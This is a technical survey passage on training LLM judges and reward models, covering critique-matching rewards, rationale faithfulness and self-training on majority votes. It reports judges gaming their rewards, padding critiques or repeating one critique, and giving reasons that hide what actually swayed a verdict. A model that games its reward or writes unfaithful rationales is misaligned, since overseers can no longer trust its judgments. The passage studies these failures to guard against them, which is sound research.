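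*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to Self-Rationalization. Its judge checks a response against a list of rules, explains its reasoning and answers yes or no for each rule. A copy of the judge then rates that reasoning from 0 to 4, and this rating is the only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the judge's new weights. The judge therefore rates its own judgments, an approach that had worked poorly for Trivedi and colleagues.

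It failed here too when the copy also answered yes or no. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73 percent. Training had only made "yes" more likely, both in the judge's verdicts and in the copy's approval of them. When the copy gave a number instead, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 72 to 79 percent. Liu and colleagues write that the numeric format preserved "token calibration", meaning that the share of yes answers stayed about the same. This differs from both score agreement and confidence calibration.

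The improvement didn't last through the whole of training. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, checked by people | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All rules of the same kind | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (response pairs) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

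After step 130, the judge continued to improve on the hard rules but got worse on everything else. To find the right time to stop, the researchers used 100 prompts with labels verified by people, and computed

$$V=\frac{A+2(1-e)}{3}$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy on the hard rules, and $e$ is the average error of the copy's ratings as a share of the four-point range. The error counts twice because training compares the ratings of two judgments, and both can be wrong. $V$ peaked at 0.742 near step 130. With an accuracy of 73.7 percent, this implies that $e$ was about 0.26, so even at the best moment the copy's ratings were off by about one point on average.

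The reward uses no human labels, but choosing which version of the judge to keep still requires them. Without them, a team might have kept the version from step 200, which was hardly better than the untrained model on medical answers and clearly worse on summaries.

Tests with other reward sources show why the copy has to be updated along with the judge. With a copy frozen at its original weights, accuracy on the hard rules never rose above 62.7 percent. A separate 27-billion-parameter checker raised it to 73.1 percent, nearly as high as the judge's own copy did, and gave better results on summaries and response pairs. On medical answers, however, accuracy fell to 79.8 percent, below the untrained model's. Rewarding agreement with the judge's own majority vote gave the worst final result on the hard rules. Accuracy rose to 65.3 percent, then fell to 56.5 percent, about four points lower than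 before training.

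## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Training methods such as Self-Rationalization, Con-J and J1 check only the score or verdict, so they depend on correct verdicts usually having good reasons behind them. In early 2026, two groups of researchers tested this by comparing judges' critiques with human-written critiques of the same responses. In one study, between a quarter and almost half of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique.

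### Why a correct verdict is weak evidence

A pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so it is right about half the time when it guesses. Suppose a judge finds the decisive difference in 60 of 100 pairs, chooses correctly in all of those, and guesses in the other 40. It gets about 20 of the guesses right, so its accuracy is about 80 percent, but about a quarter of its correct verdicts were guesses.

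A mathematics problem, by contrast, can have so many plausible answers that a model rarely guesses the right one. A model that guesses on 40 problems with 1,000 plausible answers each gets 0.04 of them right on average, so nearly every correct answer comes from sound work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that people who train models on mathematics protect this advantage by removing multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or rewriting them so that the model has to fill in the answer. A choice between two responses can't be rewritten that way.

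A judge can also beat guessing without good reasons by favoring longer and tidier responses, which are often better. If this shortcut picks the right response in 28 of the 40 hard pairs, the judge's accuracy rises to 88 percent, and the share of its correct verdicts based on bad reasons rises to 32 percent.

In one of the researchers' examples, response A gives a sound list of causes of the French Revolution, while response B mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge correctly chose A, but it cited A's better structure and wrongly stated that both responses were factually correct. A human critic also preferred A, but because B was inaccurate.

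### What a verdict-only reward teaches

Suppose a judge in training writes eight judgments of this pair. It chooses A in two because of B's mistake, chooses A in four because of A's structure, and chooses B in the other two. Under GRPO, the algorithm behind J1, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each judgment with the correct verdict gets a weight of +0.58 and each with the wrong verdict gets −1.73. The weight applies to every token of a judgment, so training makes "both responses are factually correct" more likely, with the same weight as the remark that B gets the cause wrong.

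Over many pairs, the reward still favours checking facts over praising structure if checking facts leads to correct verdicts more often. But the advantage may be small, and checking facts is harder.

How well a verdict-only reward trains a judge's reasoning depends on the task. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that marks each step of a solution as valid or invalid, then judges the whole solution, and is rewarded only for the final verdict. If a correct verdict depends on following the steps, the reward favors reasoning that actually checks them. That dependence is more plausible for a long calculation than for a comparison of two chat responses, where the judge can often find a shortcut.

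### How often critiques were flawed

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a data set in which people compared two responses and explained their preference in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one, and the judge's critique counted as flawed if the two had too little in common. The last column below combines the other two.

| Judge | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | All pairs with a correct verdict and a sound critique |
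|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 53% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65% | 44% | 36% |

The middle percentages are shares of the correct verdicts only. When a verdict was wrong, the critique was almost always flawed too. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested.

### Asking a model to rate critiques

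Asking another model to find flawed critiques would be cheaper than collecting human critiques. To test this approach, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Three models then rated the same critiques, first directly and then by comparing each critique's core arguments with those of the human critique. The table shows how many ratings matched the researchers' labels.

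| Model | Direct rating | Comparison with human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

GPT-4o mini's direct ratings were much less accurate than random guessing, so it must have leaned heavily towards one answer, perhaps by approving nearly everything. The comparison is easier because, with a human critique at hand, a model only has to recognise whether two texts make the same points. To rate directly, it has to work out which points matter. The sample is small, but for the two weaker models the differences are too large to be due to chance.

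Direct rating also has trouble with reasons that are true but insufficient. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of decisions made by fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified it. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would have been refused again. LLM judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge noticed the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Similarly, a critique may correctly point out a clumsy phrase but miss the false claim that decides the comparison.

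### A reward for matching human critiques

Wang, Wang and colleagues built the comparison with human critiques into the reward. GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from both critiques and calculates their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that match human ones) with recall (the share of human points that the judge found):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

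If the human critique has three core points and the judge makes four, two of which match, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. A score above 0.5 earns the judge a bonus:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the critique also matches}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and output in the wrong format gets −1. A judge gets no bonus for its critique if its verdict is wrong. When the researchers dropped this condition, average accuracy fell.

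Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted the reward, and the researchers kept training it alongside the judge. In a smaller experiment without these predictions, rewarding critiques on half of the pairs and only verdicts on the other half gave worse results than ignoring the critiques.

The bonus made a 7-billion-parameter judge more accurate on all seven tests. The paper reports that average accuracy rose from 61.6 to 64.8 percent, but the seven printed scores for the full method average only 63.4, so the gain is about two points instead of three. The critiques changed more visibly. On HelpSteer3, the judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after training on verdicts alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

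The judge learned to exploit the new reward too. When the researchers used recall instead of F1, it learned to make as many points as possible so that some would match. With F1, it eventually began to repeat the same critique, and the researchers had to instruct GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

### Rationale consistency

The second study, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team also started from HelpSteer3, but had GPT-5 split the human explanations into separate, specific points. Their test set has 1,000 pairs with an average of 4.4 points each.

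The judge being tested lists five reasons before its verdict. Another model then scores how well each human point matches one of those reasons, from 0 for a missing or vague match to 1 for a full one. Each reason can count for only one human point, so a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" can't earn credit for several specific failures. The assignment that gives the highest total determines the score. If $S_k$ is that total for pair $k$ and $H_k$ is the number of human points, the rationale consistency over $N$ pairs is

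$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

In one pair, the user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human evaluation made four points: Response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while Response B, which kept to the limit, left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly chose B. Of the four points, o3 missed only the hashtags, so it scored three. o3-mini scored zero, because it praised B for its emoji, clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the advertisements were under 100 characters.

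Across the test set, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on that measure. Scores were almost identical whether Qwen3 Plus or DeepSeek-R1 was used as the matching model.

Rationale consistency measures the share of human points a judge finds, but it doesn't directly penalise false statements. A judge that finds three of four human points and adds two other faults scores 0.75 whether those faults are real or invented.

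### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

The team trained two versions of a judge, changing only the reward. The first version was rewarded only for correct verdicts. The second version's training multiplied that reward by a score for the judge's reasons, so a correct verdict without any matching reason received no reward.

The score for reasons is average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come earlier in the list. For each matching reason, it takes the share of matches among the reasons up to and including that one, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points. With four human points, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42 if the judge's first and third reasons match, and (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16 if the fourth and fifth match.

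The French Revolution example shows how the two groups' rewards differ. Assume that $\lambda$ is 1, that only the two judgments that notice B's mistake match the human critique, and that their average precision is 0.4. GRPO then gives the eight judgments these weights:

| Judgments | Verdict only | Verdict plus bonus | Verdict times reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choose A and notice B's mistake | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
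| Four choose A for its structure | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two choose B | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

With the bonus, training neither strengthens nor weakens the four hollow judgments. With the product, it discourages them as much as the wrong verdicts.

These are the results for the Qwen3-30B-A3B judge, which has 30 billion parameters. The paper doesn't give its RM-Bench and JudgeBench scores before training.

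| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict times reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| RM-Bench accuracy | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like people's. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent, while the combined reward almost eliminated such reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the mismatch between verdicts and reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its aims during training, and nothing in these results suggests that. A simpler explanation is that the judge learned a shortcut.

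The gain in consistency from 25 to 37 percent is partly a gain in what the reward measured. On creative writing, which had different annotators, the combined reward raised consistency by only 1.4 points over the untrained judge. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the judge learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

Accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench is better evidence that the judge learned to check responses, because their labels come mostly from verifiable correctness rather than annotators' explanations. The 6.3-point gain on JudgeBench amounts to 22 of 350 pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter judge gained 9.1 points. Both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, but the advantage appeared on other tests, as one would expect if verdict-only training had taught shortcuts that work on HelpSteer3 but not elsewhere.

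### Later versions of the reward

Both rewards compress a human critique into one number, which doesn't tell the judge what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn human critiques into checklists instead. A second model learns from 12,000 human critiques to write a checklist for any pair, including 48,000 pairs that have only a preference label. A checker then marks each item as covered, missing or misstated. With $m$ items covered, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated, a judge with a correct verdict gets a bonus in proportion to

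$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A judge that covers three of five items and omits the other two scores 0.75. If it misstates those two instead, it scores 0.6, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission.

The checklist also helps when every judgment in a group is wrong and the judge would normally learn nothing. The judge revises one judgment using the marked checklist but without seeing the label, and the revision joins the group if its verdict is correct. Li, Wang and colleagues trained judges with 4 and 12 billion parameters and report better results on seven tests than with the reward of Wang, Wang and colleagues.

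*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) divides the reward similarly. The judge writes its own criteria and compares the responses on each one. It gets separate rewards for those comparisons, the final verdict and the format.

### When the human critique is incomplete

All of these methods treat a reason as good if people gave it too. But people rarely list everything they notice, so a judge may have a good reason that nobody wrote down.

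In one of Wang, Liu and colleagues' examples, two responses described the moves of a video game character called Valencia. The judge trained only on verdicts pointed out that one response misspelled the name as "Valcia" and wrote "novelists" for "movelist". Both mistakes are real, but the judge scored zero because neither was among the three human points. It also scored zero in an example about a programming tool, where it praised a command option that doesn't exist. The measure can't distinguish between false claims and real mistakes that the human points leave out.

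The researchers added to the problem by instructing GPT-5 to keep only the human points about faults, so a judge that prefers a story for its vivid dialogue may find nothing to match. However, the lists draw on comments from several evaluators, which makes them more complete than one person's critique. How poor a consistency of 0.4 is depends on how well one expert's list would cover another's.

The figures from Wang, Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many good reasons the comparison missed. In 100 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 18 wrong verdicts and 21 correct verdicts whose critiques were counted as flawed. If bad reasons lead to the right verdict half the time, there should be as many lucky verdicts as wrong ones. Luck would then explain about 18 of the 21, and the other three may have rested on good reasons that people didn't list. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about seven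 of 27 remain. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, none remain, because it gave more wrong verdicts (35) than correct verdicts with critiques counted as flawed (29).

This estimate assumes that good reasons always lead to the labelled verdict. It also depends on how often bad reasons lead to that verdict. If they did so less than half the time, because the pairs were unusually misleading, more good reasons would remain. Even so, unlisted reasons probably account for only a minority of the mismatches.

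The danger for training is greater in matters of taste. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit groups with other preferences, such as people in other regions or cultures. A judge that gets no reward for reasons its annotators didn't list will learn to repeat what they usually notice.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually led to the score, whether or not those reasons are good. o3-mini may really have chosen the advertisements with emoji because of the emoji, in which case its rationale was poor but faithful. A judge might also prefer a response because it is labeled as written by an expert, but then list exactly the faults in the other response that a human critic would list. Its rationale would be unfaithful despite perfect rationale consistency.

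Having the judge write its rationale before its score does little to stop a label in the prompt from influencing the score. In the formula $p(s\mid x,r)$, the score $s$ depends on the prompt $x$ as well as the rationale $r$, so the label can affect the score directly. It can also affect which faults the judge looks for. Comparing the judge's critiques with human ones can't reveal this influence.

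When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it learned to write reasons that matched the points humans made, but then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

The usual test of faithfulness changes something irrelevant in the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the same model had written both. The summaries stayed the same, but they appeared without labels, with one labelled as written by a language model and the other by older software, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative badge.

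The explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, explanations with and without labels differed by 0.75 to 0.81. But unrelated texts should score about 0.5 under the paper's formula, so these values are implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict. Different wording also doesn't necessarily mean different reasons. A second measure, of whether an explanation's language suited the labels, is more informative. It reached about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than 0.10 for the other three judges.

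Without labels, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B were nearly evenly split between the two summaries. Once labels were added, they chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons with the true labels and in all 1,000 with the swapped ones. A judge that followed the labels would have reversed its choice when they were swapped. Adding labels clearly affected these judges' verdicts, but not in the way the experiment was meant to detect.

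Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries, gave no confidence intervals, did not repeat runs with different random seeds, and used measures that depend on which model scores the explanations. Their basic prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not influence the verdict.

They also tried having the judge write notes with quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them. Labels then had almost no effect. The judges declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of unlabelled comparisons. This was usually right, since two people called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties. However, a test mostly of ties gives little evidence of how the procedure would work when one response is clearly better.

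Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a clearer test on six larger judges. They attached labels such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)" to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, then swapped the labels. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and Llama-3-70B shifted by 37 points. The largest effect was on the creative texts, where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points. None of these three models mentioned the date in its reasons for these choices.

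Two judges often mentioned the date on factual questions, Gemma-3-27B in 46 percent of cases and Qwen3-235B in 57 percent. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. Mentioning the date made their rationales more faithful, but it didn't make their verdicts less dependent on the label. A date can be relevant to a factual question, so the shift isn't necessarily a fault. But when the date influences a verdict, leaving it out of the rationale is a fault because readers can't tell that it mattered.

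These judges, too, gave the verdict before the rationale. The experiments show that rationales can leave out what influenced a verdict, but they don't show how often this happens when the rationale comes first. They also used models from 2025 or earlier.

### What this means for confidence

A fluent but wrong rationale can raise a judge's confidence without making it more accurate. Suppose a judge can hardly tell two responses apart and gives response A a 55 percent probability of being better. It then writes three sentences about A's clear structure, and the probability rises to 95 percent. If A is the better response in 55 percent of such cases, the rationale has made the judge overconfident by 40 percentage points.

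A critique that invents a fault can leave the judge as confident as one that finds a real fault. This is most likely when the confidence comes from the verdict's token probability, because, as Welch and colleagues found, the reasoning already leads to one answer before the judge gives its verdict.

An overall calibration figure can hide overconfidence on pairs where the critique is flawed. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, about 39 of 100 critiques were flawed, counting every critique with a wrong verdict, and their verdicts were right 54 percent of the time. If the judge's stated confidence had been 90 percent on every pair, its ECE would be 0.08, which looks acceptable, but it would be overconfident by 36 points on those 39 pairs. Users of the judge can't identify these pairs without human critiques, so they see only the average.

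Verdict-only training may make this worse. It more than tripled the share of one-sided praise in the Qwen team's judge, and such praise resembles the direct-path reasoning that barely reduced expected calibration error (ECE) in Yoon and colleagues' test. This is an inference because neither of the two studies of human critiques measured confidence.

Vote share can show that a judge is guessing, but not that it relies on a shortcut. A judge that has learned to prefer emoji or tidy headings will pick the same response in every sample, so the vote share will be close to 100 percent even when that response is worse.

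## How a judge's own labels reinforce its errors

A judge can also train without any outside labels. It judges each item several times, picks the better judgments by majority vote or by rating them itself, and trains on those. This makes the judge more accurate on items where most of its judgments were already right, but consistently wrong on items where most were wrong.

### What such training can add

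Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe an apparent paradox. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a model can't gain information by processing its own outputs. When a judge trains on its own labels, the only new material is the unlabelled items, which don't show which judgments are right.

Training a judge on its own labels can still improve it, because a model may have knowledge it doesn't reliably use. Suppose a judge catches a certain arithmetic slip in 70 percent of its rationales. A majority vote over nine independent samples catches it 90 percent of the time, and training on the majority verdicts teaches the judge to do in one attempt what used to take nine. The gain comes from the extra computation used to produce the votes, which adds no new information.

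Checking a rationale can also be easier than writing one. A faulty step in a long proof may be hard to find but easy to confirm once a rationale has identified it. A judge that rates its own rationales could then favour one that identifies the fault even if only one in ten does, whereas a majority vote would discard it.

### A worked case

Suppose a pairwise judge meets two kinds of pair. On 80 percent of pairs, each sample is right with probability 0.7, and its mistakes are random. On the other 20 percent, the worse response is longer, and the judge's preference for length reduces that probability to 0.3. If each sample is right with probability $p$, the majority of nine is right with probability

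$$V(p)=\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

This gives $V(0.7)=0.90$ and $V(0.3)=0.10$. If training makes each new sample match the majority label this often, the accuracy of a single sample rises from 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. A second round raises it to almost 0.80, where it stays.

The last four rows of the table use a very large number of votes, so the vote share equals the probability of the more common verdict.

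| | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample right, ordinary pairs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| One sample right, biased pairs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| One sample right, all pairs | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Majority verdict right, all pairs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Vote share of the majority verdict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| ECE of the vote share | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
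| Brier score of the vote share | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The judge starts out underconfident, with a vote share of 0.70 for verdicts that are right 80 percent of the time. After two rounds, its vote share is close to 1 for every verdict, but it is still wrong on one pair in five. A team that tests single judgments therefore sees accuracy rise by 18 points, although the majority verdict is no more accurate than before.

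Even before training, a unanimous vote is weak evidence. When all nine samples agree, the verdict is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a five-to-four split. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model of nine votes, with a hidden state in which all the voters fail more often. The same margin can come from a correct majority or a wrong one.

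The 20 percent floor is an example of a general result. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as votes are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each vote is right less than half the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also derives a floor, using a different model of shared error calibrated on votes from 28 language models.

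If the judge were instead right 62 percent of the time on every pair, its single-sample accuracy would be the same, but its majority verdict would approach 100 percent accuracy with more votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two samples per item, checked against known answers, are enough to put bounds on how much voting can help. Both samples would be right on 41 percent of pairs for the biased judge and 38 percent for the other, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

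Accuracy can also rise and then fall. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that this happens with voting when a task mixes easy items with enough hard ones. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.85 on half the items and 0.4 on the rest. If the judge trains repeatedly on majority votes over three samples, its accuracy goes from 62.5 percent to 64.6, then to 63.7 and 59.8, and eventually approaches 50. This is because accuracy on the easy items soon nears 100 percent, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling toward zero.

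### What the case leaves out

The calculation assumes that samples of the same item are independent, that training reproduces the majority labels exactly, and that each item changes without affecting the others. Two proofs show that exact reproduction isn't necessary. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, analyse GRPO with many small updates, an odd number of samples and two possible outcomes, right and wrong. They prove that training a model on its own majority votes moves its probability of a correct answer to 1 if that probability starts above one half, and to 0 if it starts below.

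He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. Under a majority-vote reward, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer with probability 0.7 rises to 0.86. A real update moves only part of the way to this optimum, but repeated updates bring the probability to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

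In one test, the same researchers trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

A judge normally trains on many items at once, and what it learns from one affects the others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this often makes wrong majority labels harmless. In batches of 64 to 128 mathematics problems, less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to a problem came from that problem's own label, and the rest came from the other problems.

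Unrelated mistakes largely cancel in a large batch of labels. If 400 wrong labels each push the model one unit in a random direction, their combined push is about √400 = 20 units, compared with 400 if they all push the same way. Correct labels do share a direction, so they dominate a large batch as long as the mistakes are unrelated.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping correct labels, either at random or by a rule based on response length. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of noise.

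| Share of labels flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The model still moved in the right direction when nearly a third of the labels were wrong at random, but it moved slightly in the opposite direction when a length rule determined which labels were wrong. Training on the model's own majority votes had an effect like that of the random errors. After this training, the majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

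This makes the worked example too pessimistic for unrelated mistakes. It may be too optimistic for a judge that prefers longer responses, because that preference is a rule that applies to every pair. Training on it could spread the error to pairs the judge used to get right.

The main prediction of the worked case also held in the mathematics experiment. On a set of 500 problems, training on majority votes raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points but raised the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote by only 2.6. Training on correct labels raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Both runs trained the same small Qwen model for 20 steps, so they don't show what happens over longer training.

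### The gap between writing and checking

When a judge rates its own judgments instead of counting votes, the result depends on how well it can rate them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the outputs of a model $f$, and let $f_g$ be the same outputs after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The gap is

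$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If training reproduces the filtered outputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, the new model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. The outputs must also vary in quality, or filtering can't improve them. A model that is 99 percent accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so the researchers also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement.

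Checking an answer can be as hard as writing one. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent of factual questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own ratings raised this by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Filtering helped more on small sudoku puzzles, where it raised the same model's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing.

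For a judge, writing a verdict and checking it are often almost the same task, because deciding whether B is better requires the same knowledge as deciding whether the verdict "B is better" is correct. The gap between how well a judge writes verdicts and how well it checks them should therefore be largest when a rationale contains something the judge can verify, such as a calculation or a quotation, and smallest when the verdict depends on taste or on a fact the judge doesn't know. This is an inference, because Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers to problems, not on judgments.

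They also found that the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds of self-training on grade-school mathematics, for models of every size tested. In the worked case, the gap likewise falls from 12 points in the first round to 6 in the second and almost none in the third. In the study, a large set of samples also became less likely to contain at least one right answer over the rounds. The researchers suggest this may be because the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers.

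### Self-training as sharpening

Huang and colleagues treat self-training as sharpening, which means shifting a model's probability towards the outputs it rates highest. In their main analysis, the rating is the log probability the original model gives the whole output. A model is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives the original model's most likely output a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts.

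The cost depends on how often the original model $\pi$ already produces that output, $y^*(x)$. The researchers define a coverage coefficient as the average over prompts $x$

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

and prove that in the worst case, the number of samples any method needs grows roughly in proportion to $C$. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this limit if the model being trained is flexible enough to imitate the selected outputs.

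This kind of sharpening takes more computation when the judge writes rationales. If a judge gives only a verdict, and its most likely verdict has probability 0.7, $C$ is about 1.4. If its most likely judgment is 100 tokens long and each token has probability 0.95, the whole text has probability of about 0.006 and $C$ is about 170. Huang and colleagues show that accepting an output that is nearly the most likely one reduces the computation needed.

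A judge's most likely text may not contain its most likely verdict. The judge may often praise response A's clear structure in the same stock sentence, but describe A's mistake in dozens of different ways. Even if more of its judgments mention the mistake, each wording is rare, so rating whole texts by their probability would favour the stock sentence. A majority vote avoids this because it counts verdicts regardless of wording.

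The theory guarantees only that the model will reliably produce the output it favours. The claim that this output is also good is an assumption, and it is false for the biased pairs in the worked case.

### How bias enters the labels

Any preference that affects a judge's votes or ratings can enter its training labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a condition under which choosing the highest-rated output does harm. If higher-rated outputs are more often faulty, choosing this way increases the share of faulty outputs, and choosing from more candidates increases it further. The share falls if higher-rated outputs are less often faulty.

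Suppose a judge rates half of its judgments 4 and the other half 5, and that 20 percent of the 4s and 40 percent of the 5s are flawed. Overall, 30 percent are flawed. Keeping only the higher-rated of every two judgments raises the flawed share of those kept to 35 percent, and keeping only the highest-rated of every ten raises it to 40 percent.

A judge's labels can reinforce its preference for its own style. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses the term "self-enhancement bias" for a model's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably. Responses that resemble the judge's own writing may therefore win more of its votes. When the judge rates its own judgments, a general preference for its own writing cancels out because it wrote all of them, but a preference for its most typical phrasing still favours whatever it already writes most often.

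Judges also tend to give high scores. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. Such scores do little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a strong positive bias in LLM judges that majority voting did not sufficiently correct. As in the worked case, voting can't remove a bias that affects most of the samples. Leniency towards both responses should largely cancel out in a pairwise comparison, but in the ablation of Self-Rationalization, the judge's leniency affected even its choice of training pairs.

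A judge's preference for length can bias its own training labels in two ways. A preference for long responses changes which verdicts win the vote, and a preference for long rationales changes which judgments get high ratings. Training on these labels may then teach the judge to write longer rationales as well as to choose longer responses.

Self-ratings can also favour confidence. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward for the model's own certainty, adjusted for length. The updates from this reward had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with updates from correct labels on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models. A judge that favours confidence would rate "B is clearly better" above "B is slightly better, although A has the stronger example", whichever verdict is right. Training on those ratings would then remove the second thoughts that improved calibration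 in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

### Why rationales can make it worse

Training on a wrong label reinforces the rationale as well as the verdict, and part of that rationale applies to other items. A judge that learns to write "A is more thorough" when A is only longer can write the same sentence about many other pairs, so its mistakes are more likely to be biased the same way, in this case toward longer responses.

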